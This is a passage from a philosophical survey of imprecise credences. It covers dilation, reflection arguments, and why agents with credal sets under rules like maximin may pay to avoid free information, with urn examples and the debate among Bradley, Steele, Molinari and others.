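They also give a betting argument for staying at 1/2. Suppose you bet one euro on how your fair coin landed each time someone announces a match. If you choose your guess by tossing a separate fair coin, your expected gain is zero whatever the bias of the coin that yours matched. But guessing at random between two equal and opposite payoffs has an expected gain of zero whatever you believe. Pedersen and Wheeler acknowledge that the same strategy is safe in Walley's case, where they think the agent's opinion should dilate.

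### The reflection argument

In his strongest argument, White grants that Mark learns something relevant and appeals to the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. According to this principle, your credence in a claim, on the supposition that you will later have credence r in it, should now be r. The principle needs an exception for people who expect to forget things or to reason badly, but Mark expects neither. He knows before the toss that he will have credence [0, 1] in heads whichever side he sees, and that he will have reached it rationally from more evidence than he has now. So by reflection he should have that credence already. But he knows the coin is fair, and it would be absurd for him to give up his credence of 1/2 because Jack has painted the coin.

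Letting his credence in G sharpen to 1/2 instead doesn't help Mark. He would have to do the same on seeing "not G", so by the reflection principle his credence in G should have been 1/2 from the start.

Joyce replies that Mark can't defer to his later opinion about heads because he doesn't yet know what it will be. There is "no single belief state for heads that you will inhabit whatever you learn". The interval is the same whichever side faces up, but the members of his credal set change places within it, as they did in the coin case. Mark's credence in heads will match his credence in G if the "G" side faces up, and his credence in "not G" if the other side does.

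Topey objects that differences of this kind don't normally matter. In his example, a different Mark can't remember who was at his birthday party. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda was there, and 0.7 for each of Becky and Carl. Jill promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda was there if and only if Becky was, or that Amanda was there if and only if Carl was. On either supposition, his credence that Amanda was there is 0.5. His opinions about the other guests will depend on what Jill tells him, but Topey thinks Mark should clearly move to 0.5 for Amanda now.

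The problem with this example is that a precise agent who conditions on everything he learns cannot know that he will move from 0.3 to 0.5. His present credence has to be the average of the credences he might move to. The example seems to work because both of Jill's statements could be true, and learning that she chose to make one of them differs from learning only that it is true. If the three guests' attendance was independent, her promise alone should raise his credence about Amanda to about 0.43, since it rules out the cases in which both statements are false. His possible credences after she speaks must then average 0.43, so they can't both be 0.5.

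Reflection works for precise agents because of averaging, and each member of a credal set still obeys the averaging rule. If a member assigns G probability g, its future probability for heads will be g or 1 − g, with equal chances, so the average is 1/2 whatever g is. Joyce prefers a version of reflection based on expectations that all the members share, and Mark satisfies it by starting at 1/2. White needs a version that applies to the interval as a whole, and that version doesn't follow from the averaging rule.

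Topey's other argument doesn't depend on the party. Suppose Joyce is right that Mark's opinion about heads after seeing "G" differs from the one he would have had after seeing "not G". The first is the same as his opinion about G, and the second the same as his opinion about "not G". The toss changes neither, so they must have been different from the start. Yet Mark has the same evidence for G as for "not G", namely none.

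Joyce's defenders can accept this conclusion in one sense, because the two claims have the same interval, which is all that the lack of evidence requires. But any member of the credal set that gives one claim a high probability gives the other a low one. Topey thinks it would be too demanding to say that two claims have the same imprecise credence only if the agent is certain that they are both true or both false. That would be too demanding if "the same credence" had to mean the same probability in every member. But one can use the phrase for equal intervals and still hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes, that the interval omits part of the agent's opinion.

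### Loss of opinion without probabilities

The intuition behind reflection has some force even without the averaging rule. If a better-informed and equally rational version of yourself would have no definite opinion about the coin, it seems that you shouldn't have one either. Eva and Stern find this somewhat persuasive, but they show that it also creates a difficulty for many people who don't use credal sets.

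They consider an agent who has no numerical credences and only makes comparisons, such as being at least as confident in one claim as in another. She may decline to compare two claims. She knows that one coin is fair but knows nothing about the bias of a second, which has a black side and a grey side. So she is equally confident in heads and tails, and makes no comparison between black and grey. After both tosses, she learns either that the first coin landed heads if and only if the second landed black, or that it landed heads if and only if the second landed grey.

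Suppose she learns the first of these and remains equally confident in heads and tails. That leaves only "heads and black" and "tails and grey", so she must have been equally confident in those two beforehand. Eva and Stern use a weak consistency rule. If she is at least as confident in X without Y as in Y without X, she should be at least as confident in X as in Y. "Heads and black" is heads without grey, and "tails and grey" is grey without heads, so she must have been equally confident in heads and grey. By the same reasoning, she must have been equally confident in tails and black. Since she was equally confident in heads and tails, she must also have been equally confident in black and grey, but she made no such comparison. She therefore has to give up her opinion about the fair coin when she learns the first statement, and the same happens if she learns the other.

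Dropping the rule of consistency makes things worse. The agent can then keep her opinion when she learns how the two coins are linked, but she loses it when she learns only how the second coin landed, which has nothing to do with the first. Eva and Stern's argument also applies to several theories that measure belief by something other than probability.

They conclude that one of three principles must be given up: being equally confident in outcomes with equal known chances, suspending judgement when there is no evidence, or deferring to one's future opinions. They don't say which. An agent with precise credences gives up the second, and has the same credence in black as in heads despite knowing much more about the fair coin.

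Giving up some deference to one's future self seems the smallest concession. Eva and Stern point out that a future self with no opinion offers no advice to ignore, though they worry that she lacks an opinion because she knows more. In White's case, the extra knowledge is about which way the toss is tied to G. Until Mark has it, every member of his credal set assigns both ways equal probability, and its credence in G makes no difference to its credence in heads. He therefore has good reason to have credence 1/2 in heads before the toss and good reason to abandon it afterwards.

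In *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue that it is always irrational to dilate, by which they mean moving, without new evidence, from a precise credence to a credal set that contains it. They also argue that it can be rational to go from an imprecise credence to a precise one. Their conclusion about dilation doesn't support White, because Mark has new evidence when his credence widens. If it bears on his case at all, it counts against widening his credence before the toss, which White's use of reflection would require.

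One of Eva and Stern's objections does apply specifically to credal sets. Suppose the agent knows that the first coin is more likely to land heads than tails. An agent who only makes comparisons can consistently keep that opinion after learning how the coins are linked. An agent whose credal set gives black every probability from 0 to 1 can't, because her credence in heads still spreads across the whole interval. The problem is less serious if her credal set was narrower. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, she will still think heads more likely than tails, whichever link she learns, as long as every member of her set gives black a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, those probabilities only need to be between 0.1 and 0.9. So the objection is strongest against the view that an agent with no evidence should have the widest possible interval,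 which one can reject while still using credal sets.

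## Why would an agent pay not to know?

White's objection to dilation is about belief, and it would stand even if Mark never had to bet on the coin. Dilation also raises a separate objection about choice. If an agent knows in advance that learning something will widen her range of probabilities, and that she will then turn down a bet she now thinks is good, she may pay to avoid learning it.

### The urn case

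Bradley and Steele illustrate this with another pair of urns. Urns X and Y hold ten marbles each. Of the twenty marbles, ten are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how many of the black ones are in X. As before, a fair coin toss determines the urn, and she may accept or decline a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white.

Let q be the probability that a member of her credal set gives to black if the urn is X. Any black marbles that are not in X are in Y, so the same member gives black a probability of 1 − q if the urn is Y. Since she knows nothing about the split, q can be anything from 0 to 1. (Only eleven splits are possible, but a member can be uncertain between them, and nothing depends on whether the set includes the values in between.)

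As long as she doesn't know which urn it is, every member gives black a probability of q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, so the bet is worth exactly 1. If she learns that the urn is X, the bet is worth

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1,

and if she learns that it is Y, the bet is worth

3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q.

| Member | Value of the bet if the urn is X | Value if the urn is Y | Value before she learns the urn |
|---|---|---|---|
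| q = 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| q = 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| q = 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q = 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

Whichever urn it turns out to be, the probability of black dilates from 1/2 to [0, 1], and the value of the bet spreads from exactly 1 to [−1, 3].

Suppose the agent follows the maximin rule (also called gamma-maximin), under which she chooses the act whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. If she doesn't know the urn, she bets, because the bet's lowest expected utility is 1 and declining gives 0. If she learns which urn it is, the bet's lowest expected utility is −1, whether the urn is X or Y, so she declines.

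An agent who uses sophisticated choice predicts what she will choose later and takes those choices as fixed when she decides what to do now. If she learns which urn it is, she will decline the bet and get 0. If she pays a fee to stay ignorant, she will take the bet, which is worth 1 minus the fee. So she will pay any fee below 1. If a unit of utility is worth $1,000 to her, she will pay $999 to avoid learning which urn it is.

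The agent knows that once she hears the result, she will no longer want the bet, even though it will still be on offer. Bradley and Steele think that any sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to avoid it. Nothing prevents her from doing this by listening and then betting anyway, but she will not want to. Whether she could commit herself to betting is a further question. She would not want to undo the learning afterwards either, because once she knows that the urn is X, she thinks that forgetting it would lead her to accept a bet that might be worth −1.

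### Two worst cases that cannot both be true

Declining the bet looks reasonable under each result taken separately, since a cautious person might well refuse a bet on an urn whose contents she knows nothing about. But she is guarding against a different possibility in each case. If the urn is X, the worst member of her credal set is q = 0, which puts all the black marbles in Y, and if the urn is Y, the worst member is q = 1, which puts them all in X. These two possibilities can't both be true, and however the marbles are split, whatever value the bet loses on one urn it gains on the other.

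The arithmetic makes this clearer. If she evaluates the bet before learning the urn, she looks for the member that gives the lowest average over the two results:

min over q of [ ½(4q − 1) + ½(3 − 4q) ] = 1.

If she evaluates it after each result and then averages, she looks for the lowest value twice:

½ min over q of (4q − 1) + ½ min over q of (3 − 4q) = −1.

When all the members of the credal set agree on how probable the results are, as they do here, learning affects a maximin agent in two opposite ways. It lets her choose a separate act for each result, which can only help, but it also makes her assume a separate worst case for each. This second effect can only hurt, because the average of the lowest values can never be above the lowest average. In the urn case, the separate worst cases lower the bet's value from 1 to −1, and the option of declining it brings her back up to 0. A precise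 agent's credal set has only one member, so the second effect disappears and learning can only help her.

This also shows where Pettigrew's argument, the second one for Good's theorem, fails. Whatever the maximin agent learns, she will be glad that she found out before choosing, because by her new standards she has avoided a bet that might be worth −1. So she satisfies the first part of the argument. But the argument then uses the Sure Thing Principle to conclude that she should want the information now, and she violates that principle. She prefers to decline the bet whether she learns that the urn is X or that it is Y, but she prefers to bet if she learns neither. Her choices are dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the plan she thinks best beforehand is not the one she thinks best afterwards.

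### How much uncertainty does it take?

The agent may pay to stay ignorant even if she knows something about the urns' contents. Suppose she knows that each urn has at least two marbles of each colour, so that q lies between 0.2 and 0.8. After she learns the urn, the bet could be worth as little as −0.2, so she declines it and will still pay any fee below 1 not to learn the urn. If she knows that each urn has at least three marbles of each colour, the bet is worth at least 0.2. She takes it whatever she learns, so she has no reason to pay anything. The probability of black dilates in both cases, from 1/2 to [0.2, 0.8] in the first and to [0.3, 0.7] in the second, but dilation matters to her only if it changes what she will do.

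In the urn case, learning makes her miss a good bet, but it can also lead her to accept a certain loss. Pedersen and Wheeler return to the coin case, where E is the event that G matches the coin. The agent must either take a bet that wins $1 if E occurs and loses $1 if it doesn't, or pay 50 cents. Before she sees the coin, the bet is worth exactly 0, so she takes it. After she sees the coin, the probability of E could be as low as 0.1, which would make the bet worth −$0.80, so she pays the 50 cents. She does this whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she would pay up to 50 cents not to see it.

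Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe an agent who has to predict whether a quantity is 0 or 1, knowing that it is 1 with probability 2/3. She can first observe something else, but she has no idea how it is related to that quantity. If she doesn't observe it, she predicts 1 and has a 1/3 chance of being wrong. If she does, then whatever she sees, the probability of 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. Her best strategy against the worst case is then to choose her prediction by tossing a fair coin, which gives her a 1/2 chance of being wrong. Observing therefore raises her expected loss by a sixth of the loss from a wrong prediction. The example comes from their earlier paper, *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004), which argues that agents with credal sets are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to the prediction.

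A maximin agent can refuse free information even if it would not dilate any event. Ellsberg's urn, with its thirty red marbles and sixty blue or yellow ones, again provides an example. The agent can choose a prize of 1 if the marble drawn is not red, or a prize of 1 if it is not blue. The bet on "not red" wins with probability 2/3, while the bet on "not blue" might win with a probability of only 1/3, so she chooses "not red". But her choice can change if she first learns whether the marble is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, "not red" wins only if the marble is blue, which might have probability 0, and "not blue" wins only if it is red, which has a probability of at least 1/3. So she switches to "not blue". Before learning anything, she thinks "not blue" might win with a probability of only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for "not red", so she will pay any fee below 1/3 to avoid the report.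 No event dilates, because learning that the marble is yellow would settle every question about its colour.

The explanation is much the same as before. After "not yellow", the worst member for the bet on "not red" is the one on which there are no blue marbles. But on that member there are also sixty yellow marbles, which would have made the bet a good one. A lack of blue marbles worries the agent only once she knows that she can't win with a yellow one. Dilation is therefore one way to produce a refusal of free information. It is an especially striking one because the agent's opinion gets vaguer whatever the result.

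Philosophers and statisticians knew of the problem long before Bradley and Steele's urn example. Good's 1974 reply to Levi and Seidenfeld, which Wasserman and Seidenfeld cite, is a three-page note whose title, *A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous*, suggests that free information can do harm. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld took up the subject in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), which Bradley and Steele say contains a decision problem similar to their own. The paper also discusses cases like that of the spoiled novel, in which the agent values ignorance for its own sake.

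### Why Good's theorem doesn't help

An agent with a credal set can refuse free information even when, according to every member of the set, learning has at least as much expected utility as not learning. Good's theorem guarantees this for each member because each is a single probability function, but the guarantee does not extend to the agent.

Bradley and Steele explain what is wrong with this by imagining the credal set as a committee. Mrs. Black is certain that all the black marbles are in X (q = 1), and Mr. White is certain that all the white ones are (q = 0). If Mrs. Black were in charge, she would want to learn which urn it is, then bet if it is X and decline if it is Y. She values this plan at 1.5. Mr. White would also want to learn which urn it is, but he would bet if it is Y and decline if it is X, and he values his plan at 1.5 too. Both value betting without this information at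 1, so each expects to do better with their own plan.

But neither of them will decide alone. If the committee learns the urn, Mrs. Black and Mr. White will disagree about the bet, and a committee that settles disagreements by the maximin rule will decline it. Both therefore expect learning to be worth 0. Each thinks it would be worth even less, −0.5, if the other made the decision. So they agree that the committee should pay to avoid the information, although each would gladly have it if the later decision were theirs alone.

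For a maximin agent, the proof of Good's theorem fails at the step where the agent who learns e picks the act with the highest v(a, e). The value v(a, e) depends on the probability function, so in the urn case it depends on q. After the agent learns that the urn is X, betting has the highest value under a member with q = 1, but the agent declines. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing later when both choices follow the same member's probabilities, and a maximin agent does not choose that way.

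Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that a precise agent can face the same difficulty. Good's argument assumes that she is certain she will update by conditioning. If she isn't certain, rationality can require her to refuse free and relevant information. In the precise case, she knows that urn X holds only black marbles and urn Y only white ones. Learning the urn is worth 1.5 if she responds correctly and −0.5 if she gets it backwards, betting on Y and declining on X. Choosing without learning is worth 1, so she should prefer not to know if the chance of getting it backwards is more than one in four. She would then refuse because she expects her later choices to be bad by her present credences.

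Bradley and Steele compare the agent to Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows that the Sirens' song will make him jump overboard. He would most like to stay untied and remain on the ship, but if he stays untied, he will jump. Similarly, the agent in the urn case can't ensure that she will bet after learning just because she now prefers to. If she chose to learn on the basis of that preference, she would be a naive chooser and would end up with 0 when she could have had almost 1.

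However, Odysseus expects the song to drive him mad, while the agent in the urn case expects to stay sane, keep the same goals and decision rule, and have more evidence than she has now. She doesn't expect to misapply the rule, either. So although paying is her best option if her later choice is fixed, it is natural to suspect that something is wrong with the way she will make that choice.

The refusal would be easier to accept from a real committee. If a divided committee always rejects projects, its members might sensibly vote on a project before reading a report that they know will divide them. Levi thought that credal sets could represent groups as well as individuals, and that an individual can be in conflict with herself as a group can. But a group may be stuck with its voting procedure because its members don't trust each other, and it is less clear why a single person should be stuck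 with one.

### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern explain the change in the agent's preferences by treating her decision as a game against a bookie, whose gains are her losses. The bookie chooses a probability function from her credal set, which in the urn case means deciding how to fill the urns. Her best strategy depends on when he chooses.

Suppose first that he has to fill the urns before the coin toss. Both then see which urn the coin picks, and she decides whether to bet. If she always bets, she can expect exactly 1 however he fills the urns, because any black marbles he keeps out of one urn have to go into the other. No other strategy guarantees her as much.

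Now suppose he fills the urns after seeing the toss. If the coin picks X, he can put all the white marbles in X, and if it picks Y, he can put them all in Y. She would then lose the bet every time, so she should decline it.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that this holds generally for the decision problems they consider, which have finitely many acts and results. If the bookie chooses before the observation, the agent's equilibrium strategy (the one she can't improve on, given what he does) is a plan that is best by the maximin rule before she learns anything. If he chooses after the observation, her equilibrium strategy is to condition every member of her credal set on what she has learned and then apply the maximin rule. With a precise agent the two games are the same, because the bookie has only one probability function to choose from. They conclude that there is no real inconsistency as long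 as the agent is clear about which game she is playing. When the bookie chooses late, learning can hurt her because he learns the result too, and the result may be more useful to him than to her.

This explains why both of her choices can seem sensible, but it doesn't justify paying the fee. If the bookie fills the urns before the toss, she can find out which urn it is, bet anyway and expect 1, the same as if she hadn't found out. If he fills them after seeing the toss, the bet will lose whether or not she knows the urn, so she gains nothing by not knowing. Paying makes sense only if he sees the toss when she does and doesn't see it when she doesn't. An agent who refuses the information in the urn case acts as though she faced such a bookie.

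In fact she faces no bookie, and the marbles are already in the urns when someone tosses the coin. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that agents usually have no such opponent and use the maximin rule only to prepare for the worst. But if she is preparing for the worst split of the marbles, it should be one split, fixed before the toss. On this view, her mistake comes after she learns the urn, when she declines the bet as though someone could still move the marbles. She could avoid it by sticking to her plan to bet, but she won't do that if she applies the maximin rule again to her updated credal set.

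### Optimists pay too

An optimistic agent has the same problem with a different bet, so the problem is not peculiar to the pessimistic maximin rule. Suppose the agent ranks acts by their highest expected utility over the credal set, and reverse the stakes in the urn case, so that the bet loses 3 on black and wins 1 on white. Before she learns the urn, the bet has an expected utility of −1 under every member of the credal set, so she declines it. If she learns that the urn is X, the expected utility becomes 1 − 4q, which reaches 1 if all the black marbles are in Y. If she learns that the urn is Y, it becomes 4q − 3, which reaches 1 if they are all in X. She therefore takes the bet whichever urn it is.

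The optimist foresees that if she learns the urn, she will accept a bet whose expected value is now −1 under every member of her credal set. She will therefore pay any fee below 1 not to learn it, as the pessimist would in the original case. Neither agent would pay in the other's case, because the pessimist declines the reversed bet with or without the information, and the optimist takes the original bet either way.

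An agent doesn't have to be a pure pessimist or optimist to refuse the information. Suppose she values each act by a weighted average, with a weight of 0.8 on its lowest expected utility and 0.2 on its highest. In the original urn case, the bet is worth 1 to her before she learns the urn and 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2 afterwards, so she too will pay to stay ignorant. Like the pessimist and the optimist, she relies after each result on whichever members of her credal set are then at the ends of the interval, and the member at the bottom when the urn is X is at the top when the urn is Y.

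## Does every decision rule for credal sets lead to refusal?

The pessimist, the optimist and the agent who averages the two all give each act a single number, however much the members of the credal set disagree about it. After learning the urn, each of them therefore has a definite preference about the bet, and that preference can lead them to pay to avoid learning the urn in the first place. Other rules don't settle such disagreements, so they permit an agent to pay to avoid free information but don't require it.

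A rule that gives every act a number can require refusal even if it is neither pessimistic nor optimistic. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar 2026) discusses one such rule, minimax regret. The agent considers how far each act might fall short of the best available act under the same member of the credal set, and picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. This rule does not require her to refuse the information in the urn case. If the urn is X, betting might be 1 worse than declining, but declining might be 3 worse than betting, so she bets, and she does the same if it is Y.

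She does refuse the report about Ellsberg's urn if the prize for "not red" is 1.3 and the prize for "not blue" is still 1. Without the report she chooses "not red", but after hearing "not yellow" she switches to "not blue". Given those choices, hearing the report might leave her 0.53 worse off (if no marbles are yellow), and not hearing it might leave her 0.33 worse off (if none are blue). So she will pay any fee below 0.1 not to hear it.

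### Rules that permit more than one act

Maximality permits an act unless a single alternative has higher expected utility under every member of the credal set. E-admissibility, Levi's rule, permits an act if it has the highest expected utility under at least one member. As *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) points out, the two rules agree when there are only two acts, as in the urn bet.

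With three acts, E-admissibility and maximality can differ. Suppose the credal set includes every probability of black from 0 to 1, and the agent can choose a bet that pays 1 if the marble is black, a bet that pays 1 if it is white, or 0.4 for certain. Under every member of the set, at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more, so the 0.4 is never the best option and E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality permits it, because neither bet is better under every member. If the agent can also toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take, that option is worth 0.5 under every member, so maximality forbids the 0.4 too. Randomizing usually makes the two rules agree, though Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that they can still differ when the credal set does not include its endpoints.

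### The urn case under maximality

If the agent in the urn case doesn't learn which urn it is, the bet is worth 1 under every member and maximality requires her to take it. If she does learn which urn it is, the bet's value ranges from −1 to 3, so maximality permits her either to bet or to decline, and she therefore can't predict what she will do. Bradley and Steele think that earlier writers had not explained how an agent should reason backwards from a choice that her rule leaves open.

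They let each member give an option a set of values, one for each way the later choices might go. For Mrs. Black, who is certain that all the black marbles are in X, the later choice is worth 0 or 3 if the urn is X, and 0 or −1 if it is Y. To average the two sets, Bradley and Steele multiply every number in each set by the probability of that urn, then add every number in one set to every number in the other:

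½ × {0, 3} + ½ × {0, −1} = {−0.5, 0, 1, 1.5}.

| What the agent does after learning the urn | Value to Mrs. Black |
|---|---|
| Bets on X, declines on Y | 1.5 |
| Bets on both | 1 |
| Declines on both | 0 |
| Declines on X, bets on Y | −0.5 |

In Bradley and Steele's version of maximality, a member prefers one option to another only if the lowest value it gives the first is above the highest value it gives the second. The rule excludes an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it. Mrs. Black values not learning at exactly 1 minus the fee. For any fee below 1.5, that value lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so she has no preference. The rule therefore excludes neither option, and the agent may either learn or pay the fee to avoid learning.

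A maximin agent pays at most 1 to stay ignorant. Maximality permits an agent to pay 1.4 to stay ignorant and then take a bet worth only 1, even though every member of the credal set ranks learning and never betting above doing this.

The limit of 1.5 depends on how one extends maximality to later choices. Molinari suggests treating the decision to learn as the choice of a set of acts, here {bet, decline}. This set rules out paying only if both acts are better than paying and then betting, according to every member of her credal set. Before she learns the urn, declining is worth 0 and paying and then betting is worth 1 minus the fee, so she may pay at most 1. Both methods permit her either to learn or to pay a fee below 1.

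### Why learning is always permitted

Bradley and Steele prove that under maximality, refusing free information is never the only permitted option. They apply Good's theorem to one member of the credal set at a time.

For each member of the credal set, there is a plan that selects, after each result, an act with the highest expected utility under that member updated on the result. By Good's theorem, the plan's expected utility under the member is at least as high as that of choosing without the information. Maximality will permit every act in the plan when the time comes, because an act that is best under one member can't be worse than some alternative under all of them. The plan's value is therefore among the values of learning under that member. The highest of those values is then at least as large as the value of not learning, so not learning isn't preferable under that member. Since this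 holds for every member, maximality permits learning.

The proof assumes member-by-member conditioning, exact utilities, sophisticated choice, and a later decision that is not itself a sequence of decisions. Bradley and Steele think it extends to infinitely many results but have not checked this. They defend their way of multiplying and adding sets as the most permissive of the plausible methods.

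That method matters a great deal. It counts every combination of later choices as possible and gives the agent no probabilities for them. Suppose instead that she knows she will settle open choices by tossing a fair coin. Whichever urn it is, she will then have an even chance of betting, and every member values learning at

½ × [½(4q − 1) + ½(3 − 4q)] = 0.5.

Under every member of the credal set, not learning has an expected value of 1 minus the fee. For any fee below 0.5, paying has a higher expected value than learning under every member, so maximality permits only paying. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds for an agent who has no idea what she will do, but it can fail for one who knows that she will choose at random.

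One could reply that she shouldn't choose at random. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) apply decision rules to an agent who must pick a strategy for all the decisions she might face before she knows which one she will face. They find that E-admissibility rejects any strategy that doesn't almost surely match what some single probability function would recommend throughout. Maximality does the same if the agent has precise probabilities for the decisions she might face and they are spread widely enough. Both rules therefore often reject choosing at random among the acts they permit, and also following different members of the credal set in different decisions.

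The urn case contains the same kind of conflict. A member with q below 1/4 would bet only on Y, a member with q above 3/4 would bet only on X, and the members in between would bet on both. No member would decline on both, yet the rules permit declining in each case separately. An agent who picked one member and always followed it would never pay to stay ignorant. But Pettigrew and colleagues wonder how her rule differs from expected utility theory combined with the view that the same evidence can justify more than one precise credence.

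### E-admissibility and a disagreement with Seidenfeld

E-admissibility has the same result in the urn case. Bradley and Steele adapt it to permit an option if, under at least one member of the credal set, no alternative is preferred to it. Under the member with q = 1/2, learning is worth 0, 0.5 or 1 and not learning is worth 1 minus the fee, so neither is preferred and both are permitted. Their proof also applies to this rule, because it shows that not learning is never preferred under any member.

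In 2004, Seidenfeld also considered free information when he compared E-admissibility with the maximin rule, and he rejected maximin. Bradley and Steele reach similar results but object to some of his less central remarks, which they think give each committee member control over choices the whole committee will make. If members had that control, each would consider a fee to avoid free information wasted, and even a permissive rule like maximality would forbid paying it.

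### The trilemma

Bradley and Steele present the whole problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
2. A rational agent may have a credal set instead of precise credences.
3. Every plausible decision rule for credal sets at least sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence.

They accept the third claim and would give up the second only as a last resort. One could also resolve the conflict by counting evidence as free only when the agent's decision rule wouldn't have her pay to avoid it, but that would make the first claim trivial. They prefer to weaken the first claim so that it requires only that avoiding free evidence never be the sole permitted option. They think this is equivalent to the original claim for a precise agent, because she can compare any two options. For an agent with a credal set it is weaker, and maximality satisfies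 it but the maximin rule doesn't.

The weaker claim removes the contradiction, and there is a real difference between a rule that makes an agent pay $999 and one that lets her keep her money. But many bad rules would also satisfy the weaker claim. A rule that permitted every act in every situation would never make refusal compulsory, so maximality's success shows little unless there are other reasons to accept the rule. Bradley and Steele's view that sensible people would ignore unhelpful evidence also counts against paying, even under a rule like maximality that permits paying without requiring it.

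They could answer that the agent is choosing between options she can't compare, not expressing a preference for ignorance. This explains why her rule doesn't settle the choice, but not why anyone should regard the payment as reasonable, given that she would do better, according to every member of her credal set, to learn the urn and bet anyway.

Pedersen and Wheeler would give up the first claim more readily. They call the principle that one should always wait for free information "not ironclad", because the usual arguments for it make strong assumptions about an agent's future beliefs, preferences and choices. They think how an agent should respond to dilation depends on her beliefs, values and goals. They may be right about the principle in general, but the agent in the urn case satisfies most of those assumptions. The trouble comes from the rule she will use to choose.

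A permissive rule also doesn't give the information a single value. In the urn case, a maximin agent values learning at −1 compared with not learning, while its value under the individual members of her credal set ranges from 0 to 0.5. Iskandar says that maximality and E-admissibility need a further convention for choosing among permitted acts before they can assign one value. In Iskandar's maximin calculations, information is never harmful, because the agent chooses a whole plan before learning the result and can choose a plan that ignores it. These calculations keep the maximin rule but change when the agent chooses.

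### Why a complete ranking doesn't help

Bradley and Steele don't think any rule for credal sets can do better than maximality. An agent who doesn't maximize expected utility has to give up one of the axioms behind expected utility, and they see two plausible candidates. She can give up the complete ranking of her options, as maximality does, or keep the ranking and give up independence, as the maximin rule does.

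Independence is the principle that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer "A if Z occurs, otherwise C" to "B if Z occurs, otherwise C", whatever C is. Suppose an agent violates it outright. She prefers A to B, but prefers the package with B to the package with A. Seidenfeld devised a decision tree that makes her pay for ignorance:

- On the upper branch, she finds out whether Z occurs. If it does, she chooses between A and B, and if it doesn't, she gets C.
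- On the lower branch, she chooses between the two packages without finding out whether Z occurs.

She can predict that she would choose A on the upper branch if Z occurred, so going up amounts to taking the package with A. On the lower branch she can have the package with B, which she prefers. She will therefore pay a small fee to go down, where she chooses before learning whether Z occurs.

In the urn case, for example, let Z be the event that the urn is X, A declining the bet, B taking it, and C a bet on Y that the agent can't turn down. If the urn is X, a maximin agent prefers declining, which is worth 0, to a bet that might be worth −1. But the package with B is a bet on whichever urn it is, worth exactly 1, while the package with A is a bet on Y alone and might be worth −0.5. So she will pay any fee below 1.5 to take the lower branch.

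The tree works against any sophisticated agent whose preferences reverse in this way, whatever her reasons for them. Pettigrew and colleagues find that such a reversal also makes her rule undermine itself. If the choice between A and B will arise only if Z occurs, and she can leave instructions for it now, she will leave instructions to choose B, although her rule would have her choose A when the time came. (Bradley and Steele also cite a theorem by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton as closing off complete rankings without independence.)

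This argument shows that a complete ranking can't do better, but not that every incomplete ranking must permit refusal. Pedersen and Wheeler describe a rule that they say excludes refusal. When E-admissibility permits several acts, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected utility under the least informative probability function, roughly the one that spreads its probability most evenly. In the urn case, this is the member with q = 1/2. Betting has the highest expected utility under that function whichever urn it is, so she has no reason to pay.

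However, the rule excludes refusal only if she keeps using the same member. Suppose twelve black marbles and eight white ones are split between two urns, ten to an urn, and the bet wins 9 on black and loses 11 on white. Before she learns which urn it is, the probability of black is exactly 0.6, so the bet is worth 1. Afterwards, the probability ranges from 0.2 to 1, and the least informative value is 0.5, which makes the bet worth −1. If she picks the least informative function afresh each time, she will decline the bet on either urn, so she will pay up to 1 not to learn which it is. If she keeps the member that gave black a probability of 0.6 in both urns, she will bet either way and never refuse free information, but she will be choosing as a precise agent would. So the example gives Bradley and Steele's pessimism some support.

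### Deferring to one's better-informed self

Molinari grants that agents with credal sets may pay to avoid evidence, but argues that they can value it in another sense, by treating their better-informed selves as experts. White's version of reflection can't express this kind of trust, because it conflicts with dilation, so Molinari replaces it with a principle about gambles. A gamble is desirable to an agent if it has positive expected utility under every member of her credal set. She has Strong Total Trust in an expert if, on the supposition that the expert finds a gamble desirable, she does too. Weak Total Trust requires only that, on the same supposition, she doesn't find the opposite side of the gamble desirable.

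Molinari proves that an agent always has Strong Total Trust in the self who has learned which result in an evidence partition is true. The proof assumes that every member of the agent's credal set assigns positive probability to every possibility. If a gamble is desirable after each of several results, it has positive expected utility according to every member conditional on each of those results, and therefore also conditional on one of them being true. The theorem doesn't depend on any theory of how to make a series of choices.

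Strong Total Trust is compatible with refusal, as an equivalent formulation shows. Imagine a sealed box that contains whichever of two acts the informed self prefers, or a default act if she has no definite preference. Under Strong Total Trust, the agent never thinks the box worse than the default, and thinks it better if the informed self might prefer the other act. In the urn case, let the default be betting. The informed self has no definite preference, so the box always contains the bet and is worth 1. But if the agent actually learns which urn it is, she doesn't have to take the default. She may decline the bet, and under the maximin rule she will.

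So Molinari's result guarantees deference only where the informed self has a definite opinion about a gamble. It doesn't help in the urn case, where dilation has removed that opinion. The result depends only on the credal set, so it also holds for the maximin agent who pays $999. Molinari says that supporters of the maximin rule may not accept this account of which gambles are desirable, but thinks there are other reasons to reject their rule. The characterization in terms of boxes covers choices between two acts, and it is an open question whether a similar one exists for choices among more than two.

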